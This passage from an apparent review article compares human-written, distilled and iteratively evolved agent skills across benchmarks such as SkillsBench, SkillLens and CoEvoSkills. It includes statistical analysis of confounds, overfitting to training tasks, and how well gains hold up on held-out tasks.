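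### Length, budget and the plain-prompt control

A longer skill can hold more advice, but it also uses up more context. Li and colleagues describe a sliding window of 8,000 tokens that drops the oldest turns when it fills up. In a window that small, a 5,000-token skill could displace much of the agent's own work. If one author writes 500 words and the other 5,000, the result reflects both the quality of the advice and the effect of its length. Researchers can set a maximum length for both authors and add a condition with irrelevant text of the same length as the skill to measure that effect separately.

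Another control is a plain one-sentence prompt, which shows whether a whole skill helps more than a brief instruction. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (September 2026), Luu asked GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to implement Zstd, a data compression format, in the programming language Rust. Luu tested 26 prompts and four skills. Most of the prompts added a brief instruction such as "Use test-driven development", and one added nothing. Luu ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort levels, and the main score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

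The prompt with nothing added did well above average. A skill that Luu wrote did reasonably well, while three public skills that Codex had recommended did worse than average. The most useful comparison involves Hegel, a library that tests code on many generated inputs. In one condition the agent was told to use Hegel, and in another it was given the library's official skill, which is more than 20,000 tokens long with its reference file. Correctness was slightly lower with the skill, possibly by chance, and the cost was 26% higher at medium effort and 41% higher at the top setting. Luu attributes the extra cost partly to the agent rereading the skill and partly to the additional work the skill prescribed.

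All of these results come from one programming task, and Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking. The results also depend on whether agents read the skills, and they opened one of them in only 108 of 160 runs. Still, the Hegel comparison has a control that SkillsBench lacks. On SkillsBench's flood-risk task, for example, the curated skill names the right statistical distribution. A one-sentence hint with that name might produce much of the gain, in which case it would matter less who wrote the rest of the skill.

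Budgets, such as the number of attempts at a task, are harder to equalise than length. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the skills it had found before it began a task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the pass rate was 57.7% with no skills, 61.4% with the skills as found and 65.5% with the rewritten ones. But to rewrite the skills, the agent first read the task, tried to solve it and judged its own attempt. Some of the gain from rewriting may therefore come from having a second try. The right control would be an agent with no skills that could also make a practice attempt and keep notes.

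When the agent rewrote the skills without seeing the task, the Terminal-Bench score was 63.3%. On SkillsBench, with the curated skills in the collection, rewriting them without seeing the task raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 42.0%, while rewriting them with the task raised it to 48.2%. A model can therefore look like a much better author when it sees the task and practises on it than when it doesn't.

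The budget for each side, human or model, also has to cover the writing. An expert's hours and a model's tokens have no natural common unit, so researchers can set a sum of money for each side or report results at several budgets.

### How large does a difference have to be?

Even a well-controlled comparison can produce a gap by chance. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to take the difference between the two versions on each task, then see how much those differences vary. If their standard deviation is s and there are n tasks, the standard error of the average difference is

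$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Assume a standard deviation of 35 points. That would happen if half the tasks didn't change and the other half moved by about 50 points, some up and some down. With the 87 tasks in SkillsBench,

$$SE = \frac{35}{\sqrt{87}} \approx 3.8, \qquad 1.96 \times SE \approx 7.4.$$

The 95% interval is therefore about 7.4 points on either side of the result. A 1-point deficit in one configuration has an interval from −8.4 to +6.4, so it is compatible with a moderate loss, no effect or a moderate gain. An 11-point deficit has an interval from −18.4 to −3.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The deficit could still come from unread skills or another fault above, because the interval covers only random variation.

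The margin would be 5.3 points if the assumed 35 points were 25, and 9.5 if they were 45. By this standard, the 3.0 points that Claude gained from public skills alone in Liu and colleagues' test could be due to chance, as could the 2.0 points that Kimi lost and the 0.8 that Qwen lost. Liu and colleagues take those two losses as a sign that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models, which may be true, but differences this small can't establish it.

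More trials per task would help up to a point. Part of the variation comes from real differences between tasks, and part from an agent passing on one run and failing on the next. If τ is the standard deviation of the real differences, v is the average variance of a single pass-or-fail result within a task, and each condition has k trials, then

$$s^2 = \tau^2 + \frac{2v}{k}.$$

Suppose v is 0.10, the variance for a task the agent passes about 89% of the time. With three trials and s at 35 points, τ would be about 24 points. Running ten trials per task instead of three would shrink the margin from 7.4 to 5.8 points, but even unlimited trials would leave it at 5.0. Reducing it further would require more tasks. Testing more models on the same 87 tasks has a similar limit, because an unusual set of tasks affects every model's result.

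Individual skills were harder for Han and colleagues to assess because each had only ten requirements and one run per condition in each configuration. They found a significant effect for 6 of the 98 skills, four positive and two negative. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 98 skills with no effect would produce up to about five false alarms. The two largest effects, +17.7 and −17.0 points, are more convincing because they had the same direction in all four configurations. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the other 92 skills may have effects too small for this test to detect.

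### A design that would isolate authorship

The review of SkillsBench suggests having one person write the task and another write the skill from a general description or a few example tasks. The same approach can be used to compare human and machine authors. For each type of task, researchers would first write a set of test tasks with their verifiers and keep them hidden from the skill writers. They would then give several people and several independent runs of a model the same description, examples, tools, length limit and budget. With only one author on each side, a single excellent expert or poor draft could decide the result.

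People in the first group would work without AI, with a record of their sessions as proof. A second group could use AI freely, since many people now write that way. Nobody would have a verifier until the second round, when every author would get the same number of verified test runs on the example tasks. Reviewers who don't know who wrote each skill would check every skill for errors under the same rules. If the best drafts are selected, the method would be the same for both sides.

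A fresh agent would then attempt the test tasks in five conditions:

- no added text
- a one-sentence hint
- irrelevant text as long as a typical skill
- the human-written skill
- the AI-written skill

The harness would load each text in full, and the model and its settings would stay the same. The difference between the last two conditions would be the effect of authorship. A separate experiment could let the agent decide whether to open the skills, which would test how well human and machine authors write skill descriptions. Repeating the main experiment with a solver from another company would show whether skills written by a model help only that model.

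The experiment would need about 380 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and about 1,070 for a 3-point difference, assuming the same spread of 35 points. The real numbers would be higher because tasks that share a skill tend to succeed or fail together. With 380 tasks, five conditions and three trials, one solver would make 5,700 runs, fewer than the 9,396 in SkillsBench's main results. The number of runs therefore seems manageable, and the larger obstacle is probably finding enough experts to write the skills by hand.

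## Do skills distilled from a model's own past attempts help?

A distilled skill is one that a model writes from records of earlier attempts at similar tasks. The model can check those records to see where an agent goes wrong, whereas it has to guess when it writes a skill in one pass. Distilled skills usually raise scores by a few percentage points, though they lower them in a sizeable minority of cases. They do worse than human-written skills on most tests that compare the two, partly because an agent has little to learn from a task it has never solved.

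### From attempts to a skill

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, kept the method of distillation deliberately simple, so that the results would depend on the models rather than on clever engineering. Their study, which they call SkillLens, has five steps:

1. The target, the model that the skill is meant to help, attempts a set of training tasks. Each attempt goes into a pool, with a record of every step and of whether it succeeded.
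2. An extractor, which can be the same model or a different one, reads each attempt separately. It writes down up to three patterns, such as a strategy that worked or a mistake to avoid.
3. The extractor merges the patterns from ten attempts at a time, combining duplicates and dropping weak ones, and repeats this until one list remains. With 200 attempts, that would take three rounds (200 → 20 → 2 → 1).
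4. The extractor turns the list into a single skill of at most 3,000 characters.
5. The target attempts held-out tasks, which neither model saw while making the skill.

The last step puts the skill's full text in the target's prompt, so unread skills can't distort the results as they may have in SkillsBench.

Let Δ(E, M) be the score of target M with a skill from extractor E, minus its score with no skill. Huang and colleagues average this difference in two ways. Extraction efficacy measures how good a model is at writing skills, and target evolvability measures how much a model benefits from them:

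$$EE(E) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \Delta(E, M), \qquad TE(M) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{E \in \mathcal{E}} \Delta(E, M).$$

Here 𝓜 is the set of targets and 𝓔 the set of extractors. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing spreadsheets, the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote skills for six targets. Their scores rose by 14.66, 4.50, 5.33, 6.17, 3.34 and 1.16 points, so its extraction efficacy was

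$$EE = \frac{35.16}{6} = 5.86 \text{ pp}.$$

GPT-5.4's gain makes up over 40% of the total. Without it, Flash-Lite would still have the highest average, at 4.10 points. The full average covers six different skills, one from each target's own attempts.

### Gains in three pairings out of four

Huang and colleagues tested six targets and five extractors from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, served only as a target because it couldn't reliably follow the format for writing skills. With five types of task, this gave 150 pairings, and each score is an average of three runs. Skills raised the score in 75% of the pairings and lowered it in 25%. Across all 150 pairings, scores rose by an average of about 2.3 points.

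| Test | Average gain | Pairings with a loss | Extractor with the best own score (EE) | Extractor with the best skills (EE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | +0.5 pp | 14 of 30 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (+1.62) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (+1.62) |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheets) | +3.6 pp | 4 of 30 | GPT-5.4 (+1.67) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (+5.86) |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | +2.1 pp | 4 of 30 | GPT-5.4 (+2.45) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (+3.11) |
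| SEAL-0 (questions that need web search) | +2.3 pp | 10 of 30 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.12) | GPT-5.4-mini (+4.85) |
| BFCL-v4 (calling software tools) | +2.9 pp | 5 of 30 | Qwen3.5-35B (+1.84) | GPT-5.4-mini (+4.25) |

The model that scored highest without skills wrote the most useful skills only on ALFWorld. On SpreadsheetBench, SEAL-0 and BFCL-v4, the top scorer wrote the least useful skills of the five models. It came last by just 0.03 points on BFCL-v4, and a gap that small could easily be chance, but the reversal was larger on SpreadsheetBench, where GPT-5.4 was the top scorer.

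Some of the losses are probably due to chance too. Only 17 of the 37 exceeded 2 points. All five results for a target on one test are also compared with the same no-skill score, so if that score was high by chance, all five skills would look worse than they are. Even so, adding an untested distilled skill is risky. On SEAL-0, one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's skills lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 5.7 points, while GPT-5.4's skill for the same model raised it by 10.7.

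Gains varied as much between targets as between extractors. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 gained from all five extractors, averaging +4.93, while Qwen3.5-9B averaged −1.69. Each target had its own pool of attempts, so the difference could come from the attempts or from how well the model follows a skill. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues gave the same skills to all six targets on SpreadsheetBench. A skill from GPT-5.4's attempts raised every target's score, by 1.8 to 9.5 points, while one from Qwen3.5-9B's attempts lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. Both the quality of the attempts and the model that uses the skill therefore matter.

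In 25 of the 150 pairings, the same model was both extractor and target, which is the closest this design comes to a model improving itself. Those pairings gained 2.4 points on average, with 19 gains, 5 losses and one unchanged. The same five targets gained 2.6 points when a different model wrote the skill, so models learned about as much from their own reading of their attempts as from another model's reading of them.

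These gains may shrink in the harnesses that people use at work. The main spreadsheet test ran in a simple script. Huang and colleagues repeated part of it in Claude Code and Codex, where the average gain over 12 pairings was only 0.4 points. Agents also scored higher there without skills. GPT-5.4, for example, passed 53.5% of the tasks in Codex and 37.2% in the script. A better harness may already prevent some of the mistakes that the skills address.

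### What failures can teach

Huang and colleagues also varied the share of successful attempts in the pool from 100% to zero. They used GPT-5.4-mini as the extractor and tested three targets on three types of task. Pools of failures alone produced the worst skills. Mostly successful attempts worked best for SpreadsheetBench and SWE-bench Verified, while mostly failed ones worked best for ALFWorld. Failed attempts in ALFWorld often reveal actions that the simulator doesn't allow, which helps as long as the pool also contains some successes.

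A failed attempt is more useful if the extractor can find out why it failed. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method that Huang and colleagues simplified. When an attempt fails, a model acting as analyst can open the files, compare the output with the correct answer and test a possible fix. It discards any failure it can't explain. Skills made only from these failures often worked well. In mathematics, for example, they were the most reliable kind, with gains of 0.5 to 5.0 points over no skill, whichever models wrote and used them.

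Ni and colleagues also tried a version in which the analyst made a single pass over the log, without access to the files or the correct answer. This version did worse in most settings. The full method needs tasks with known answers, but these came from training tasks, so using them isn't leakage.

### Why reading a skill doesn't reveal its worth

If people could recognise a good skill by reading it, they could discard harmful ones before use. Huang and colleagues tested whether skills can be judged this way, using GPT-5.4 in place of a human reader. GPT-5.4 compared two skills for the same target and type of task and picked the one it expected to lead to better performance. Each of the 151 pairs received nine votes, and the two skills in each pair differed in measured effect by more than half a point.

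The judge picked the better skill 46.4% of the time, no better than chance. Some errors were unavoidable, because a measured gap of half a point may not reflect a real difference. But on the easy cases, where the measured gap was at least 5 points, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so it must have been selecting for some quality associated with poor results.

One pair of spreadsheet skills for GPT-5.4 suggests what that quality was. The weaker skill, which raised the score by 4.3 points, has sensible general advice such as "Resolve the contract before coding" and a reminder to edit minimally. The better one, which raised it by 14.7 points, warns that nothing in the test environment evaluates spreadsheet formulas. A formula written into a cell therefore leaves no result there, so the skill recommends calculating the value in Python and writing that instead. It also recommends deleting rows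 from the bottom up, because deleting a row changes the position of the rows below it.

Someone who has never watched an agent fail on these tasks can't know that formulas are the main cause of failure. The held-out tasks share the training tasks' environment, so a skill that covers that environment's quirks scores better on them. Outside the test, advice to avoid formulas could be bad, since people who ask for a spreadsheet often want formulas that update.

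Huang and colleagues rewrote one skill as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and plain prose, and found that the layout had no significant effect on any of the six targets. Changing the extractor had a significant effect on five of them.

They then looked for criteria that do predict results. GPT-5.4 compared 17 pairs of skills with large measured gaps and proposed seven possible criteria. Huang and colleagues kept three:

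- the skill explains the mechanism behind a failure
- it gives concrete steps that name the actual tools and objects
- it lists specific actions to avoid

With these criteria, the judge's accuracy on the 151 pairs rose from 46.4% to 73.8%. It would probably be less accurate on new skills, because the criteria came from the same set of results the judge had to predict.

As a better test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the criteria help a model write new skills. They added the criteria to the extractor's instructions and tried the resulting skills on three targets and three types of task. All nine scores were higher than with the original skills, by 1.55 points on average. The gains ranged from 0.38 to 3.69 points. Several were tiny, but nine gains out of nine would be unlikely by chance. As a control, they used seven criteria that GPT-5.4 had proposed without seeing any results, such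 as clarity, completeness and a neutral tone. These generic criteria didn't help. The average fell by 0.59 points, but a single drop of 6 points accounts for that whole loss, so the control doesn't show that they do harm.

An improved skill can still be worse than no skill. Qwen3.5-35B scored 57.2% on ALFWorld without a skill, 53.7% with the original skill and 54.1% with the improved one.

### Distilled skills against a human-written one

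SkillLens has no human-written condition, so it can only show whether distilled skills are better than no skill. Ni and colleagues also tested Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill, which they treat as human-written. They used 200 spreadsheet problems for training and held out another 200 for testing. Two models, Qwen3.5-122B and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B, each attempted problems, analysed their attempts and revised a skill, starting from either their own one-pass draft or Anthropic's skill. The pass rates below are for models using skills they revised themselves, based on both successful and failed attempts.

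| Skill | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 19.0% |
| One-pass draft | 26.2% | 20.2% |
| One-pass draft, revised from attempts | 40.2% | 24.5% |
| Anthropic's skill | 48.3% | 9.7% |
| Anthropic's skill, revised from attempts | 69.8% | 29.7% |

The one-pass drafts made little difference, as in SkillsBench, but revising them using the model's own attempts improved them. Whether the revised draft beat Anthropic's skill depended on the model using it. With the larger model, it trailed Anthropic's skill by 8 points, although a version made only from failed attempts scored 49.0%, roughly matching Anthropic's. With the smaller model, the revised draft did far better, mainly because Anthropic's skill halved the model's score. Both models did best with a human-written skill that they had revised from their own experience.

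The summary of the Trace2Skill paper gives a much larger number, a gain of up to 57.65 points on questions about tables from Wikipedia. That is the distilled skill's gain over a one-pass draft, which scored 23.7%. Anthropic's human-written skill scored 74.7% on the same questions, 6.7 points below the distilled skill.

### A wider comparison, on 20 tasks

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares human-written and AI-written skills more broadly than a single spreadsheet skill allows. It uses 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench. Each task has several versions with different data, for a total of 100 versions. Six Claude and Gemini models each wrote skills while seeing only one version of each task, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted every version.

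The agent passed 10.2% of the task versions when it had no skill and 74.5% when it had human-written skills. With skills that models wrote in one pass, it averaged 30.4%. In the condition closest to distillation, the model wrote a skill, tried the task with it, reviewed its own attempt and revised the skill once. The agent averaged 31.1% with those skills, closing about a third of the gap between no skill and human-written ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's one-pass skills had the best result of any model and method, at 38.8%.

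Reviewing an attempt therefore added almost nothing on average. This is a weaker form of distillation than Huang and colleagues tested, because the model had only one attempt to learn from and wasn't told whether it had succeeded. When Zhong and colleagues let Sonnet continue for four rounds on office tasks, its score rose briefly and then fell sharply. Sonnet improved steadily when it could instead question a "teacher" model with access to the human-written skills.

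As in SkillsBench, the choice of tasks favoured human-written skills. Zhong and colleagues kept a task only if the agent usually failed it without a skill and could pass every version of it at least once with the human-written skill. This also made the baseline easy for any skill to beat, because without one the agent scored zero on 13 of the 20 tasks and could not do worse. On travel planning, where the agent scored 40% without a skill, skills that models had revised after one attempt cut its score to 3.3%.

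The human-written skills also had two practical advantages. A third of them included scripts, while almost none of the generated ones did, and the agent used 88% of the human-written skills it received but only 67% of those that models had revised after an attempt. These differences can't easily explain a gap of 43 points, but they make its exact size uncertain.

### Skills for tasks the agent has already solved

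In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a more complete system of the same name on SkillLearnBench and SkillsBench. The system is an agent program from ByteDance that writes skills, checks them, repairs those that fail and keeps notes on each one. They compared it with Codex and Claude Code, running GPT-5.5 in all three.

| Benchmark | Agent | No skill | Self-created skills | Human-written skills |
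|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillLearnBench | MUSE-Autoskill | 43.0% | 48.0% | 72.0% |
| SkillLearnBench | Codex | 39.0% | 40.0% | 68.0% |
| SkillLearnBench | Claude Code | 33.0% | 37.0% | 63.0% |
| SkillsBench (75 tasks) | MUSE-Autoskill | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |
| SkillsBench (75 tasks) | Codex | 44.8% | 47.5% | 57.6% |
| SkillsBench (75 tasks) | Claude Code | 42.4% | 44.3% | 56.2% |

Self-created skills beat no skill but trailed human-written ones in every row. On SkillLearnBench, each agent attempted each of the 100 versions once, so MUSE-Autoskill's 5-point gain over no skill is only five extra passes and could be chance. It trailed human-written skills by 24 points, which is much harder to explain by chance.

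On SkillsBench, Lin and colleagues could make a skill only when the agent had a usable earlier attempt to distil. MUSE-Autoskill produced skills for 47 of the 75 tasks, and the other 28 were scored as zero in the test of self-created skills. On those 47 tasks, MUSE-Autoskill scored 74.9% with no skill, 81.2% with human-written skills and 85.2% with its own.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge a large caveat to that apparent win over human authors. Each skill came from a successful attempt at one task, and the agent then used it on the same task. The researchers inspected the skills and found no stored answers, but some contained file names, folder paths or numerical ranges from the original run. A skill like this may be closer to a record of a solution than to a general method. It can also preserve an approach that worked once by luck. On a heating-control task, the agent passed 80% of its runs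 without a skill and 20% with its own skill, which had copied a calibration routine that wasn't reliable on fresh data.

The skills also helped outside MUSE-Autoskill, the program that wrote them. Hermes, another agent program running GPT-5.5, scored 59.0% on the 47 tasks with no skill, 64.3% with human-written skills and 82.8% with MUSE-Autoskill's skills. However, the tasks and model were the same as in the test with MUSE-Autoskill itself.

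The 28 tasks without a self-created skill explain why human-written skills won overall. MUSE-Autoskill's published averages imply that it scored zero on all of them without skills:

$$\frac{75 \times 46.95 - 47 \times 74.92}{28} \approx 0.$$

Counting those tasks as zero therefore didn't put its own skills at a disadvantage against the no-skill condition. With human-written skills, the same calculation gives

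$$\frac{75 \times 59.67 - 47 \times 81.17}{28} \approx 23.6\%.$$

The entire lead of human-written skills on SkillsBench came from tasks the agent had never solved by itself. The agent had no successful attempts at those tasks to distil, while people could supply a method it hadn't found.

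## Can skills refined by repeated testing beat human-written ones?

An evolved skill is one that a model writes, tests and revises over several rounds. In two studies on SkillsBench, evolved skills beat curated ones, by 17.6 percentage points with CoEvoSkills and by 4.3 points with Skill∞. The CoEvoSkills gain depended partly on documents that people wrote for each task, and the Skill∞ gain could be due to chance. Evolved skills tend to lose part of their advantage on tasks that the model didn't practise on.

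### The loop

Most methods for evolving a skill repeat the same steps:

1. A model drafts a skill or takes an existing one.
2. An agent attempts one or more tasks with it.
3. The model reads the records of the failures and edits the skill.
4. The agent tries the edited version, which replaces the old one only if it passes some check.

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, write this as a formula. If s_t is the skill after t rounds, F_t is the feedback from the agent's attempts and E is the model that does the editing, then the candidate is s′_t = E(s_t, F_t), and

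$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s'_t & \text{if the candidate passes the check,} \\ s_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The check might use tests the model wrote for itself, the real verifier on the same task, or a separate set of validation tasks. The choice affects what the final score means. A skill that passes the real verifier on its fifth try at one task has helped an agent solve that task, but it may be useless on others.

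### How CoEvoSkills works

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, split the work between two model sessions. The skill generator gets the task's instructions, some background documents and Anthropic's skill-creator guide. It writes a skill, usually with scripts, and attempts the task with it. The surrogate verifier is a separate session that sees the instructions, the input files and the generator's output, but neither the skill nor the benchmark's real tests. It writes its own set of tests V = {e_1, …, e_n} and scores the output y by the share that pass:

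$$\tilde{R}(y, V) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[e_k(y)].$$

If any test fails, the surrogate verifier explains the likely cause and the generator revises the skill. Once every test passes, a fresh agent attempts the task with the skill and the real verifier grades the result. If that attempt fails, the generator receives only the fail result, and the surrogate verifier writes harder tests. The loop stops when an attempt passes the real verifier, or after five checks with the real verifier or 15 repairs. If no version passes, the system returns the one that the real verifier scored highest.

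One task asks for a planet's orbital period, to five decimal places, from measurements of a star's brightness. The first version of the skill failed all 15 of the surrogate's tests. The next two versions passed the surrogate's tests but only three of the four real ones, because the surrogate accepted any period within 1% of its own estimate. The generator then switched to a more accurate search algorithm and passed all four. Zhang and colleagues attribute this switch to the repeated scores of 75%, although by their own description the agent should have seen only "pass" or "fail".

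The curated skills for this task have 1,096 lines of documentation and no code, and they list three algorithms as equal options. The evolved skill has 64 lines of instructions that recommend one algorithm, plus 142 lines of tested Python. The most useful curated skills in SkillsBench also often included ready-made scripts.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 85 SkillsBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code:

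| Condition | Pass rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 30.6% | 5 |
| One-pass skills | 32.0% | 5 |
| Skills the model tested and revised by itself, with skill-creator | 34.1% | 5 |
| CoEvoSkills without the surrogate verifier | 41.1% | 1 |
| Background documents only, no skill | 42.4% | 1 |
| Curated skills | 53.5% | 5 |
| CoEvoSkills | 71.1% | 5 |

The prompt in both the curated and the evolved condition included an instruction to use the installed skills, so the gap probably isn't due to agents leaving skills unread. The evolved skills also raised the pass rates of six other models by 35 to 44 points. Those models attempted the same 85 tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the skills help on other tasks.

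### What the evolved skills had that the curated ones lacked

The background documents are the biggest problem for the claim that models write better skills than people, because they make the winning skills partly human work. Zhang and colleagues describe the documents as general knowledge with no solution procedures. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, reran the published code and report that it includes a document for every task, which the CoEvoSkills team wrote and checked. Reading the documents alone raised the pass rate by 11.8 points. The generator is also prompted to build every concept and rule from them into the skill.

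The generator could also fit its skill to one task more closely than a human contributor could. SkillsBench forbids contributors from putting a task's file names or constants into a skill, while CoEvoSkills prompts the generator to base its logic on the actual input values. Access to the real verifier gave the generator less of an advantage, because SkillsBench contributors had it too.

Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to a mismatch between how people explain procedures and how agents work. Their main example is natural science, where the curated skills lowered Claude's score. In the revised SkillsBench, however, curated skills helped most in natural science. The human documents and the repeated testing seem to me a simpler explanation.

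### Skill∞ and its smaller win

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to improve the skills and to attempt the tasks with them. The agent that improves the skills follows a skill called the meta-skill. It reads records of the attempts, writes one or two candidate skills at a time, has a separate reviewer examine them, and decides when to stop, with a limit of four candidates per task. The agent that attempts the task decides whether to open the skill, as it would in normal use.

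Tao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna in the Codex command-line program on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with five trials each. With skills written in one pass, the model scored 42.9%, slightly lower than with no skill.

| Field (tasks) | No skill | Curated | Skill∞ without self-improvement | Skill∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (83) | 45.5% | 56.4% | 55.9% | 60.7% |
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0% | 47.1% | 54.3% | 65.7% |
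| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4% | 68.6% | 54.3% | 51.4% |
| Natural science (14) | 50.0% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| Finance (9) | 28.9% | 37.8% | 22.2% | 26.7% |
| Office work (14) | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Media (9) | 55.6% | 68.9% | 62.2% | 84.4% |
| Industrial (11) | 23.6% | 41.8% | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0% | 40.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% |

Curated skills did better than evolved ones in cybersecurity, natural science and finance, and the two tied in office work. Evolved skills in cybersecurity and finance were no better than having no skill. Much of the evolved skills' overall lead came from five mathematics tasks, and without those tasks it shrinks from 4.3 points to about 1.3.

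Skill∞'s overall lead could be chance, because the margin of error with 83 tasks is about 7.5 points, assuming the same 35-point spread as in earlier calculations. Skill∞ also beat curated skills with an older model, GPT-5.6 Luna (66.5% against 61.2%), and in another harness, OpenCode (56.9% against 53.3%). Those results make a real advantage more likely, but they come from the same tasks, so an unusual set of tasks would affect all of them. Curated skills led in natural science in all three settings.

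The improving agent could read its training tasks in full, including the tests and reference solutions, and it received scores on a validation set. Tao and colleagues took the tasks from a dataset released with an earlier method, SkillEvolver, and don't explain how the training tasks differ from the 83 scored ones. On a task about exporting the parts of a 3D scene, the improving agent read the program that generates the correct files and put that program's rule for grouping parts into the skill, along with a script. The starting skill had failed every test trial, and the new one passed all five. A person who wrote both the task and its curated skill would also have known the rule, so a human-written skill could have the same advantage.

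"Self-improvement" here means that the agent also revises the meta-skill, the guide it follows when it improves other skills. The language model doesn't change. Under the original guide, the agent could adopt a candidate that only tied with the previous version, as long as the edit addressed a known failure. Under the revised guide, the agent must first confirm from the records that the edit made progress on that failure. The agent adopted 54% of tied candidates under the revised guide, compared with 83% under the original.

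This step raised the pass rate from 55.9% to 60.7%. Without it, Skill∞ scored level with the curated skills. The 4.8-point gain is within the margin of error, and scores fell slightly in cybersecurity, natural science and industrial tasks. The agent revised its guide partly by studying a 3D-scene task that apparently also counts towards the final score, so this step too may have been tuned to the test.

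### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

To test this, Piao and colleagues divided each of their benchmarks into training, validation and test tasks, and kept the test tasks hidden until every method had chosen its final skill. Five of the methods revise a skill for up to 20 rounds, and a sixth writes one skill and never changes it. All used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B.

The training gain is the score with the skill minus the score without it on the training tasks, and the test gain is the same difference on the test tasks. Retention is the test gain minus the training gain:

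$$\text{Retention}(s) = G_{\text{test}}(s) - G_{\text{train}}(s).$$

SkillOpt, for example, edits a single short document and keeps an edit only if it passes a check on the validation tasks. On spreadsheet tasks, it raised the training score from 42.5% to 67.5% and the test score from 27.5% to 40.0%. The gains were 25.0 and 12.5 points, so retention was −12.5 points, and half of the training gain did not carry over to the test tasks.

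Six methods on six benchmarks gave 36 results. The skill improved the training score in 21 of them. Of those 21, five kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Ten of the 36 test scores were lower than with no skill.

| Benchmark (test tasks) | No skill | One-pass skill | Five evolving methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets (40) | 27.5% | 32.5% | 20.0–40.0% |
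| Clinical-trial analysis (17) | 58.8% | 64.7% | 52.9–64.7% |
| Bioinformatics (23) | 43.5% | 39.1% | 30.4–43.5% |
| Bugs in real software (40) | 17.5% | 20.0% | 15.0–25.0% |
| Clinicians' questions (40) | 23.9% | 28.6% | 29.7–32.4% |
| Scientific visualization (20) | 58.3% | 57.6% | 54.8–61.4% |

Averaged over all six benchmarks, the evolving methods gained 1.5 points on the test tasks and the one-pass skill gained 2.2. Leaving out one of the five evolving methods, the prompt optimizer GEPA, raises their average to 2.6. Either way, up to 20 rounds of revision added little or nothing to a single draft. The test sets are small, so one task can change a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points, and the clinical and bioinformatics results share one training run. Some of the training gain also disappeared on the test tasks because some skills had done well in training by luck.

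Another reason is that some edits turn the fix for one task into a rule for all of them. Piao and colleagues found harmful edits of this kind, including one in a SkillOpt run. The skill had required a summary file only when the task called for one, and the edit required it every time. This raised the training score by 5 points but lowered the test score by 5. An early edit in the same run, which added general checks on the output files, had raised the training score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10.

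Their own method, GSO, tries to avoid this by keeping only a general guide to writing skills. People wrote the first version of the guide, and the model revises it. For each new task, the model uses the guide to write a new skill, then discards that skill afterwards. GSO had the best test score on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. However, it also had an extra model call, a check of its own output and one retry on each test task. The other methods had none of these, so GSO's higher scores may not be due entirely to the new kind of skill.

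None of these tests included a human-written skill. In them, evolved skills often did worse on new tasks than in training, but a human-written one might have too if its author had tested it only on the training tasks.

### When one pass is luck

Tan and colleagues built SkillPlumber, which tries to identify the instruction in a skill that caused a failure. A model labels each instruction as followed, not followed or not relevant in a given run. In their example, a skill includes an instruction to give a total in US dollars, but the agent skips the conversion because every order is in euros. The instruction was right, so the revision clarifies that the agent should convert the total even when all orders share one currency.

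The loop ran for up to five rounds on each failed task and stopped at the first pass. On 87 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 35 with the starting skill, 59 with SkillPlumber, and 52 with CoEvoSkills. It also solved 52 with SkillRevise, which repairs skills using a stored list of principles. In this comparison, CoEvoSkills ran without its background documents and started from the same skill as the other methods.

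These counts flatter every method, because each failed task got several chances. When Tan and colleagues gave the unchanged starting skill six chances, it solved 51 tasks. They then froze the final skills for the 52 tasks that had failed at first and ran each one three more times:

| Skill | Solved during revision | Average solved in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Starting skill | 0 | 7.0 |
| SkillRevise | 17 | 7.3 |
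| CoEvoSkills, without documents | 17 | 13.0 |
| SkillPlumber without instruction labels | 19 | 17.0 |
| SkillPlumber | 24 | 22.0 |

SkillRevise's apparent gain almost vanished, while most of SkillPlumber's was real. CoEvoSkills also showed a drop in its original test. It found a skill that passed the real verifier for 75 of 85 tasks (88%), but the average pass rate in later runs was 71.1%.

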